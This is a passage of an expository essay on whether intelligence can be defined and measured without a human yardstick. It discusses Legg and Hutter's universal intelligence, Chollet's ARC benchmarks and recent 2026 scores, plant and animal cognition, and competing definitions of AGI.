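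Some evidence suggests that ordinary choices do less harm. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness sampled random programs in a tiny programming language, used them as environments, and tested several agents on them. Over long runs the agents ranked in the expected order, from one that acted at random up to a cut-down version of AIXI. The results were similar when Legg and Veness gave the language 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5. This check is limited because it varied only one language and did not test very different ones.

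### Can anyone calculate it?

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that does a job, you would have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern. Nobody can check for every pattern, but the definition is still the right one, and statisticians test for as many patterns as they can.

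A practical test can replace Kolmogorov complexity (K) with a measure that also counts running time, an idea from Leonid Levin. José Hernández-Orallo had already done this in the late 1990s with the C-test, a set of letter series whose difficulty is calculated rather than based on how many people get them wrong. The series a, d, g, j (next is m) has complexity 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next is g, because two series alternate) has complexity 12. When people took the test, the results looked sensible.

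Whichever version of the complexity measure K a tester uses, simple environments dominate an agent's score. A single environment with a K of 100 has a weight below one part in 10³⁰. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises this weighting because almost all environments have a K above 100, yet together they contribute almost nothing to the score. Writing a novel or running a hospital would presumably count for little.

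The formula also leaves out how an agent arrives at its actions. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent can get arbitrarily close to the top score by using a lookup table of what AIXI would do for enough steps, then repeating one action for ever. Ned Block had made the same kind of objection to the Turing test. Legg and Hutter had already replied that they don't care whether an agent is clever or absurdly inefficient, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites the formula's omission of computation as a difference from its own theory, which counts the work a system does. If part of being intelligent is managing with limited time and memory, as it is for any animal, then Υ doesn't measure that part.

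### Goals as rewards

Assuming that goals come from outside as numbers is convenient, but strange for living things. Legg and Hutter accept that a person's rewards, such as the pain of touching something hot, are internal and do not come from the universe. They couldn't simply put the reward inside the agent, though, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the world, but they made it part of the environment to keep things simple.

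A tester who uses rewards has to find something that the subject wants and will keep wanting, such as food for a hungry dog. An LLM in ordinary use has no reward channel, so the tester would have to type the reward into the conversation and ask the model to maximise it. That relies on language, which the reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) leaves out goals and measures the computing capacity that makes achieving them possible. But it also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which again raises the question of which computer to use. The paper considers the objection that it merely redefines intelligence, and replies that there is no agreed definition. That is true, but the same defence could be made for every rival definition.

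### The no-free-lunch argument

Some critics say that universal intelligence is impossible because of what David Wolpert and William Macready called "no free lunch" theorems. According to these theorems, every method does equally well on average if all possible problems count equally. For example, a rule might predict the third digit of a three-digit binary sequence from the first two. Each of the four possible openings, such as 0, 0, is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another, so any rule is right once and wrong once for each opening. Every rule therefore gets four of the eight sequences right, including "continue the pattern" and "do the opposite".

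Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem does not apply to their definition, because it does not weight all environments equally. But it follows that one agent can outscore another only because some environments weigh more, so the ranking of agents depends on Occam's razor, which sets the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats their work as a conscientious attempt at a definition but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

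There are two ways to defend Occam's razor here. The first is that our world is fairly simple, so skill in simple environments is useful. A measure that depends on this claim about our world is less universal than it looks. The second is that preferring simple explanations is part of what intelligence means. Legg and Hutter lean this way in one of their examples. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. For the first twelve, you get the note whenever you say yes. At the thirteenth, any sensible person says yes, and the questioner shoots them. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, because it was the best bet given what the player knew.

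On Earth, specialists often do better than generalists. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that agents with initial knowledge of our planet would outperform AIXI here, and recommends against riding in a car driven by AIXI. People and animals start out with a good deal of such knowledge. The AI researcher François Chollet uses the same point to argue against universal measures in general, and it underlies a public dispute between Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun about whether human intelligence is general at all.

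### One test for everything

Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe wanted a test that could be given to any kind of subject, at any speed, and stopped at any time. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, complain that psychologists' tests for people and animals lack a mathematical basis or cannot be applied to every kind of system, and that most have both faults. They named the new field universal psychometrics. Its subjects are what *AI Evaluation* (2014) calls the "machine kingdom", which includes every cognitive system, individual or group, whether artificial, biological or a mixture.

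The project needed better tests than those already available for machines. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) argue that feats such as winning at chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy!* are too specific to measure intelligence. They were replying to the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who had proposed using IQ tests instead. But in 2003 Pritika Sanghi and Dowe had written a very small program that scored respectably on many IQ tests and could do nothing else. Psychologists testing people don't face this problem, because a person who can answer IQ questions can also do other things.

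Universal psychometrics separates a task from its interface, which is how the subject receives the task and gives its answers. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) illustrates this with people who had lost ordinary means of communication. Others thought Kate Allatt was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. Scott Routley answered yes-or-no questions in a brain scanner by imagining different things. Nobody would say that these people became more intelligent when someone found a way for them to communicate. A universal test therefore keeps the task the same and adapts the interface to each subject. The interface must not give away part of the answer or hide part of the question.

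Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues had tried this out a year before the 2012 paper, in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011). Each environment was a small network of cells connected by possible moves. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved through it in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones, and the subject did not know which was which. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and random moves would average 0. The test had seven environments, with three to nine cells each, and 350 moves in all.

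Twenty people from a university department played by clicking on coloured squares. The designers gave the characters meaningless symbols, rather than a skull and crossbones for Evil, for example, so that people could not guess from what they already knew. They were compared with Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both tended to do worse on more complex patterns.

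The experiment shows that people and a program can take the same test, with no words or pictures that favour people. It does not show that they are equally good at it, because the paper's statistics are consistent with a true difference anywhere from about 0.05 in the people's favour to 0.09 in the program's. The researchers had also tried 400 settings of Q-learning on similar environments and used the best one, whereas the people had no such preparation. Nor does the experiment show that the test works for every kind of system, because no animal took it.

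The result does not show that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university lecturer. The researchers wrote that they "do not consider Q-learning very intelligent" and concluded that the test was not general enough. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later said more exactly that the prototype may still be a universal test, but it does not measure intelligence properly. Construct validity is therefore a problem here too, even though the test has no human content. The possible reasons they list include the simple patterns, the lack of any social behaviour, and the fact that the test did not adjust to the subject's level as their original design would have done.

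The result could also be read as a small piece of evidence that people don't do much better than a learning program on tasks unrelated to human life, a question Legg and Hutter had raised in 2007. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues rejected this reading and blamed the weighting of environments. They said that weighting by simplicity fills the test with very simple patterns and leaves almost no room for rich interaction, and they wanted more weight on social skills and on building up knowledge step by step. These abilities may well be part of intelligence, and crows and chimpanzees have some of both. But people are also unusually good at them, so the change moves the test some way back towards a list of human abilities.

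### Plants, slime moulds and thermostats

Biologists who want to define intelligence without reference to humans usually start from what organisms do to stay alive. The broadest definitions include all living things. Slijepcevic (2020), in *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning*, argues that life itself is a cognitive process, that organisms "from bacteria to animals" are cognitive agents, and that human intelligence is a small part of the range. Drake's equation, which estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy we could talk to, includes a factor for the fraction of planets with life on which intelligent life develops. If all living things are intelligent, that factor is always 1, and calling an organism intelligent tells us no more than calling it alive.

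*Who Owns Intelligence?* (Gardner, Furuzawa and Stachura, 2024) collects more specific examples that make people take plant intelligence seriously. Goldenrod under attack by beetles gives off chemicals, and nearby goldenrod responds by growing faster and producing its own defences. *Nasa poissoniana*, a flower of the Peruvian Andes, raises its stamens shortly before a pollinator is due, and seems to adjust when the time between bee visits changes. Slime moulds, which have no nervous system, find efficient routes and learn from experience.

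The usual objection is that definitions broad enough for these cases also count thermostats as intelligent. Gogola and colleagues include in their table a definition by the AI researcher David Fogel, who counts as intelligent any system that "generates adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments". A thermostat does this in any house. A plant that bends towards the light works in much the same way. A hormone called auxin makes the cells on the shaded side grow longer, which tips the stem towards the light.

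One way to exclude thermostats is to define intelligence as a property of living things, but this also excludes every other machine, whatever it can do. Slijepcevic accepts this, describing AI as a derivative of human intelligence and living forms as far more sophisticated than machines can ever be. Such a definition favours organisms in general rather than humans in particular.

Another reply is to require more than a fixed response. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report the common view that only adaptation by the individual counts, not responses that evolved in the species. By that standard, the bending stem and an ordinary thermostat fail, while the Andean flower may pass. A "learning" thermostat, which detects when the household gets up and adjusts its schedule, passes, and it adapts in much the same way as the flower.

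Universal intelligence deals with the thermostat better because it has no cutoff between intelligent and unintelligent. Every agent scores above zero, since some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. A thermostat follows one rule and ignores its rewards, so it should do about as well as an agent acting at random and worse than the simplest learner. The learning thermostat would do a little better. The measure therefore rates a thermostat as slightly intelligent. That rating seems right for a plant as well, but the drawback is that nobody has tested a plant this way.

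### Gardner's symptoms

Gardner and colleagues don't offer a new definition. They borrow a method from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who had proposed "symptoms of the aesthetic" in place of a definition of art. Something with most of the symptoms, such as an epic poem, counts as art, and something with few or none, such as a sales bill, does not. Their own symptoms of intelligence are:

1. solving a problem that the species may face, or trying to;
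2. creating a product that may benefit the individual, the group or the species;
3. communicating information that matters for survival or thriving;
4. improving through practice, teaching or feedback;
5. training other members of the species;
6. showing awareness or consciousness.

"Species" here includes computer systems. For each symptom, a judge decides whether the candidate clearly has it, possibly has it, or lacks it, or whether nobody can tell.

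Gardner and colleagues find by this method that many animals are intelligent and that computer systems clearly are. They find plants harder to judge, but think it reasonable to call a whole plant species intelligent, even if they would hesitate to say the same of a single rose bush. They decline to rank individuals within a species, which is all an IQ score does. They also warn that showing several signs of intelligence is not always enough, since they don't want to call tractors and vacuum cleaners intelligent.

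A list of symptoms handles mixed cases better than a definition does, and it makes disagreements easier to locate. Two people who disagree about LLMs may agree on the first five symptoms and differ only on awareness. But the list favours social animals. Communicating and training others are separate symptoms, though Gardner and colleagues admit that they are related, so a social animal gets credit twice. An octopus normally lives alone and dies around the time its eggs hatch, so it has little chance to train others. Awareness, which Gardner and colleagues call the most impressive human capacity and the most elusive, is also the symptom that judges are least able to check in anything other than a human.

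Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that humans proposed the list and that other kinds of judge, including a suitably prompted LLM, might choose differently.

### Where the human judgement goes

Legg and Hutter made a stronger claim, that universal intelligence is "in no way anthropocentric". This is hard to dispute as a description of the formula's wording, which doesn't refer to people. However, their main evidence that the formula measures intelligence is that it grew out of definitions of human intelligence and ranks simple agents as one would intuitively expect. Legg and Veness judged their approximation in the same way. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues rejected a result because it rated people as equal to a program they did not consider very intelligent. In each case, the researchers checked the measure against their existing views about which systems are more intelligent.

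It is hard to define intelligence without reference to humans. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares several candidate definitions and finds that one based on adapting to an environment is simpler than one based on learning efficiently, which has to assume unlimited computing resources. Simplicity doesn't depend on humans, but another of the paper's criteria is how closely a definition matches the concept it is meant to make precise, and that concept comes from people talking mostly about each other.

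The formal approach makes the judgement explicit. In an IQ battery, the choices are hidden in the selection of questions, whereas anyone who dislikes the reference machine or the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula can change them and work out what happens, as in the two-button example. Someone could also drop the weights and report a separate score for each kind of environment, though they would still have to decide which kinds to include. In every version the tester also sets the goals, so an animal in a universal test pursues whatever the tester has chosen to reward, which may have little to do with what it is good at getting for itself.

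A non-anthropocentric definition of intelligence can start from human impressions. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare intelligence tests to early thermometers, which people built before they knew exactly what temperature was. The first thermometers had to agree roughly with people's sense of hot and cold to be believed. Later, people came to trust thermometers over their own sense of touch, and they now accept that a metal spoon and a wooden one from the same drawer are at the same temperature, although the metal feels colder. People cannot yet trust universal intelligence tests in this way. When one gave a surprising result in 2011, its makers had good reasons to blame the test and no independent theory of intelligence that could have justified believing the result.

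## Are there good reasons to keep a human yardstick?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that researchers should deliberately measure AI against people, and he calls a human-centred frame of reference necessary as well as legitimate. He thinks Legg and Hutter were wrong to want one scale for every possible agent. Nobody yet has a trusted test on that scale.

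Chollet accepts most of the complaints about human-centred tests. He says that IQ batteries contain only tasks that humans can do, that psychologists check these tests against things humans value, such as success at school, and that people have often failed to recognise intelligence in octopuses and even in other cultures. Pointing out these biases again therefore doesn't refute his argument for keeping a human yardstick.

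### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet starts from a problem with measuring skill. A developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task, either by building in the solution or by supplying unlimited training data. For example, a program could store a vast number of video-game situations with the right move for each, and in a new situation copy the move from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations it could master any video game, but it would be no better prepared for a different game.

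Chollet uses the same reasoning to explain why skill at chess is much better evidence of intelligence in a person than in Deep Blue. The person had to learn the game, while Deep Blue's skill came from its programmers' ability to learn. He concludes that skill at one task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn many new things.

He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks go beyond what it has met before. His full formula also weights tasks by their value and allows for different courses of training. Without those parts, it comes down to

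intelligence = average over the tasks of D / (P + E)

where D is the generalisation difficulty (how much of the task the training did not cover), P is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and E is how much relevant information it took in while learning.

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, and for both D is 0.6 and P is 0.1. If one needed an E of 0.2 and the other an E of 1.1, the first scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 and the second scores 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Chollet's exact version measures all three quantities by the lengths of programs, so, as with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate it and the result depends on the choice of computer. In practice, a tester has to control prior knowledge and experience through the design of the test.

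*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. That seems right. An elderly judge who learns slowly would do badly by Chollet's definition, but most people would still call the judge intelligent.

### Why the range of tasks would be human

The phrase "a stated range of tasks" brings humans into the definition. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner can beat chance only on problems that suit its assumptions, so anyone who calls a system general has to say which problems they mean.

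Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim and throw well too, and a statistician would find a general factor of fitness. The human body isn't general in any absolute sense, since it would die almost anywhere in the universe, but it is surprisingly adaptable. Bodies that evolved for running on the East African savanna can climb Everest and swim the Channel.

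He thinks minds follow the same pattern. People are very good at finding a short route through a modest number of points on a map, because they can do it largely by eye. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule: always go to the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, struggle in three, and are practically helpless in four.

If human generality is limited in this way, testing "general intelligence" means choosing some range of tasks. Chollet says the tasks relevant to humans are currently the only range people can meaningfully assess.

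The need to state a range of tasks is well supported, and Legg and Hutter's weights are in effect one way of stating it. The claim that the range has to be human is weaker, because researchers can assess animals on the animals' own terms. When Clayton and Dickinson tested whether scrub jays remembered which of their hidden food had spoiled, the task mattered to jays and the researchers knew what success would look like. Chollet's case for a human range is stronger for general-purpose AI, which has no way of life that a tester could draw tasks from. Developers build it to do things for people, so human tasks are at least an obvious place to start.

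### What the ARC puzzles assume

Chollet published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), along with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one grid before a change and one after. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old rules should not help.

ARC keeps prior knowledge roughly equal by assuming only what psychologists call core knowledge, the understanding of the world that people seem to be born with or acquire very early. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists the parts of this knowledge: objects persist and can collide or hide one another; shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides; things fall and bounce; and some objects are agents that pursue goals. The designers avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

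This makes ARC fair to people from different cultures, but it remains a test for minds that start out like human ones. Chollet admits this and describes ARC as a measure of a human-like form of intelligence.

The foundation that now runs the tests released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind, in March 2025. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan.

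The score on each level depends on how many moves the AI needs compared with people:

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the AI's number of moves. An AI that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. There is a small bonus for beating the baseline, but a cap prevents it from lifting the total above 100%.

The foundation also used human performance to select the games. It tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level. So its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people can solve each one, not that a typical person would solve them all, although six or more people finished many of the games. The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed the level.

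### The scores so far

At the release of ARC-AGI-3, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By November 2026 the strongest models had practically full marks. These are some of the figures from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
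| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Inkling 2 Small nearly matches the leaders on the original puzzles but makes almost no progress in the games. That is a good reason to distrust any single version of the test as a measure of learning ability.

The foundation has another reason to distrust scores on the older puzzles. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by the numbers that ARC uses for them, although nobody had given it that code. Its training had evidently included ARC data. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions, so that its skill comes from the sheer amount of practice. ARC-AGI-3 has two hidden sets of games, deliberately unlike the public ones, to make this harder.

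ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With that reasoning preserved, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average, partly by inventing its own shorthand for the objects and rules of each game. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games, but found that a model that understood a game usually played it about as efficiently as people do.

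By this measure, the best models learn unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people. But the measure counts only the moves made in the game, whereas Chollet's definition also divides by everything the system brought with it, and Astra brought an enormous amount of training. Human players bring a lifetime of experience too, and nobody knows how to put the two in the same units. Astra's near-perfect run also cost about $19,000, while human players received about $13 per game attempted. The small systems in the foundation's offline competition, which run on a single graphics processor for nine hours, score far lower. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports 16.53% for its own system on the competition's hidden games and 1.21% for an earlier prize winner.

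ARC Prize does not call Astra an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a person across the board. It points out that the games are small, predictable and closed, unlike the real world. The foundation had said at the launch that full marks would not prove AGI, so it has not changed its criteria in the way people complain about. It has also kept the same definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can. No finite test can confirm that a system meets this definition, because someone can always propose another skill. It would help to know in advance how many failed attempts to find a gap would be enough.

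### Definitions built from human abilities

Other researchers define AGI by a list of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading model in intelligence testing, which puts g at the top, about ten broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones below those. Carroll, one of the psychologists the theory is named after, reanalysed more than 400 studies of g.

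They adapted tests used on people, gave each of ten broad abilities 10% of the total, and scored two models:

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
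| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had listed no scores for newer models on the project's page, so the 57% is not a figure for current AI.

The most useful part of the table is the zero for storing memories, which the total hides. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to simple averaging because a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs a person's overall functioning, and it varies how heavily weak abilities count. A geometric mean, for example, multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's total would be zero. That seems too harsh for a machine, because the argument is based on how severe weaknesses affect people, and software around a model can make up for some of its gaps, as it did when it preserved Astra's reasoning between moves.

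A deeper problem with using a human model of abilities is that the evidence for the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes entirely from differences between people, so it gives no reason to think that AI systems vary along the same ten dimensions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates Hendrycks and colleagues' approach highly for its tested methods and for stating exactly whom it compares AI with, but notes that they don't say whether performing well when prompted is enough.

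Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) takes a similar approach. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine the others. Shane Legg, a co-author, had earlier proposed with Hutter the formula that makes no reference to people.

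Burnell and colleagues would test an AI and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education on the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people the AI outperforms. The result is an ability profile, with no single total score. They disregard how a system produces its answers, and they expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to AI and some AI abilities to have no human counterpart.

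So far this is a plan, and the published profiles are of imaginary systems because there are no good tests yet for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build them in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

The plan also shows how easily a human yardstick can set a standard that most people would fail. One of its milestones is an AI that scores above the median person on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet this standard. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, one in eleven would. An AI that reached the milestone would be well ahead of a typical person, and an AI that just missed it might still be ahead.

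### Are people general at all?

All these definitions rely on the assumption that humans are a good example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, disputed this in December 2025, saying that people are specialised and only seem general to themselves because they cannot see the problems they are unable to think about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

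In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026), LeCun and three colleagues deny that they confuse the two ideas and say that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that even if the brain could compute anything with unlimited resources, its memory, time and attention are finite, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

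Both arguments prove too much. LeCun's applies to any physical system, not only to humans. A rule might give a yes or no for every pattern of 20 black or white squares. There are about a million patterns, so there are 2 to the power of about a million possible rules, and almost all of them are random lists of answers that can't be stated more briefly than by writing out the whole list. With a million squares instead of 20, no computer, crow or person could even store most of the rules. So if being general means handling most possible problems, nothing is general.

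Hassabis's argument has the opposite fault. An ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory can also compute anything computable, but few people would call it generally intelligent for that reason. People disagree about how much a system can learn with the time, memory and data it actually has, and an appeal to unlimited resources doesn't help settle that.

Chollet's evidence is more relevant because it is about actual people and their limits. People learn many things that evolution never prepared them for, such as algebra and the piano, but fail at others that a short program does easily. "General in a limited sense" is therefore a fair description of human intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues call this phrase a contradiction in terms, but "general" can describe a range that is broad but limited, as it does in "general practitioner".

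Goldfeder and colleagues' best example is chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest player of all time, yet he would lose to programs that are not hard to write. They conclude that humans are bad at chess, and that Carlsen only looks good beside other humans. The example shows that human performance isn't the natural upper limit of a scale. But calling humans bad at chess compares them with machines, which doesn't give an objective standard either.

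### Replacing AGI with adaptability

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would have this kind of intelligence if it could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. They see no reason to pursue breadth for its own sake, since a system that specialises in folding proteins should do that better than one that must also fold laundry.

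They judge rival definitions by whether the goal each one sets is feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject Hendrycks and colleagues' definition because human abilities aren't general, and Legg and Hutter's because nothing with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. The second objection fails because universal intelligence is a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, an objection that Legg and Hutter had already answered.

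Their own proposal still uses a human yardstick. "Exceed humans at any task humans can do" defines both the tasks and the pass mark by reference to people. For tasks that people can't do, the test is usefulness, which they leave undefined, though they mention economic value and social agreement as options. Either would mean usefulness to humans. Measuring the speed of learning also requires choosing new tasks and allowing for what each system already knows, so the proposal needs most of Chollet's framework. They accept that their definition is closest to his.

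They disagree with him about whether to keep comparing AI with people. They say a human baseline can help early on but distracts from the goal once systems are meant to surpass humans. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this view, but count against their expectation that models of the ChatGPT type would be brittle over long interactions because errors compound. If each step had a 1% chance of a fatal error, a run of 100 steps would succeed only 37% of the time. Astra finished long games anyway, presumably because it could see the result of each move and correct its mistakes.

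### Human abilities as a place to start

The philosopher Ali Boyle offers a way to use human abilities without making them the standard. *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (Boyle, 2023) starts from disputes that never seem to end. Rats will free a trapped cagemate even when they gain nothing by it, and some researchers call this empathy. Sceptics reply that real empathy would aim at relieving the other rat's distress, so an empathetic rat would move away if that helped. Optimists answer that a person may hug someone who would rather be left alone, and we still call that empathy. People argued in the same way over whether a move by the program AlphaGo, which no human Go player would have made, was creative.

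Boyle suggests treating such questions as being about natural kinds, which are categories that scientists need to explain and predict things in some field. Different fields can need different categories. For example, the brown bears on Alaska's ABC Islands are descended from both polar bears and brown bears. A geneticist can correctly count them as polar bears because they can breed with polar bears, while an ecologist can correctly exclude them because they don't live or look like polar bears.

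Boyle calls a category an investigative kind when researchers guess that its members belong together and use it to look for what unites them. Scientists began this way with the big white bears of the Arctic. Human empathy, memory or planning can also be investigative kinds. Researchers start from the human cases, look for something similar in rats or machines, and then find out whether one explanation covers both. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adopt this idea for LLMs in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They say that researchers presumably have to start by comparing LLMs with people, but that a human ability is only a first template, and a system can have a mental capacity without matching the human version.

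An LLM or a cuttlefish can have a capacity even if its version differs from ours. Cuttlefish and AlphaGo both do something like imagining possible futures, though neither has a hippocampus, the part of the brain central to this in people. A category that includes both would be of little use to a neurologist studying human patients, but someone studying why such abilities evolve might well need it.

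The search can also change what people think about the human ability. Psychologists have long described insight as suddenly solving a problem after being stuck. Robert Epstein explained apparent insight in pigeons by ordinary learning, then explained people's behaviour in a classic insight test the same way. Other researchers have suggested that the "aha!" is only a feeling that comes with problem solving. Boyle thinks reasonable people could respond by dropping the idea of insight, splitting it up or redefining it.

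Boyle's proposal works well for disputes where the two sides want the category for different purposes. It is less helpful when they share a purpose, because it doesn't specify how much an ability can change before it becomes a different one. Boyle admits that this is hard to do in advance, and requires only that the category still include the familiar human cases. Researchers using the method also look only for abilities that people have noticed in themselves, so starting from human memory or planning would not have led them to look for a bird's magnetic sense.

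### Which uses hold up

The case for a human yardstick is strongest when the aim is to model people. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish a human-level system, which does as well as people, from a human-like one, which gives similar answers, makes similar mistakes and is unsure about similar things. A calculator is far above human level at arithmetic but not at all human-like. Being human-like matters most when a system has to simulate how people will react to a message or work smoothly alongside them. When a question has no correct answer, such as whether a joke is funny, the spread of human opinion is the only standard available.

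That standard has to come from the answers people actually give, and often it doesn't. Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine widely used AI tests of social and everyday reasoning and gave them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. On one test, about whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The official answer for one remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", was unsupportive, but most people found it fairly supportive, so a model that answered as they did would have been marked wrong.

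Human abilities are also a reasonable but rough guide to how useful an AI will be to people. Jobs are organised around what people can do, so comparing a system with people can suggest where it is likely to fail. A system that can't remember yesterday's instructions, for example, will cause trouble in most offices. Burnell and colleagues use adults with a secondary education as their sample for this reason, but they still say that anyone deploying a system must test it on the real work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict which jobs AI will take over.

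The human yardstick is defensible in Boyle's form, as a place to begin research, but not as a condition that an animal or a machine must meet before anyone credits it with intelligence or a mind. Chollet's argument doesn't support that second use either. He says that intelligence very different from ours could exist and have value, and that people can't yet measure it well. A low score on ARC is therefore no evidence that an octopus is unintelligent, because the test assumes a human starting point and the octopus has a different one.

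The human yardstick also fails as the top of a scale, even for AI systems that do human tasks. ARC-AGI-3 gives no extra credit for performance more than slightly above the human baseline, which made sense when every model scored below 1%. GPT-6.2 now scores 100%, so the test can't measure whether the next model learns faster.

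## Do language models think in a sense comparable to people?

GPT-6.2's full marks on ARC-AGI-3 don't settle whether it thinks its way through the games as people do, or whether it thinks at all. People who argue about this usually mix up three questions:

- Results: can the model do what a thinking person can do?
- Process: does it get there by the same kind of steps?
- Kind of mind: does it have whatever else people have when they think, such as experiences and a point of view?

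Whether a system gets the same results as a person, whether it uses the same process, and whether it has a mind are separate questions. A pocket calculator gets the same sums as a bookkeeper by a different process, and few people think it has a mind.

### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) makes the best-known argument that language models think in a sense comparable to people. It argues that current LLMs have general intelligence and that anthropocentric bias keeps people from seeing it. It starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

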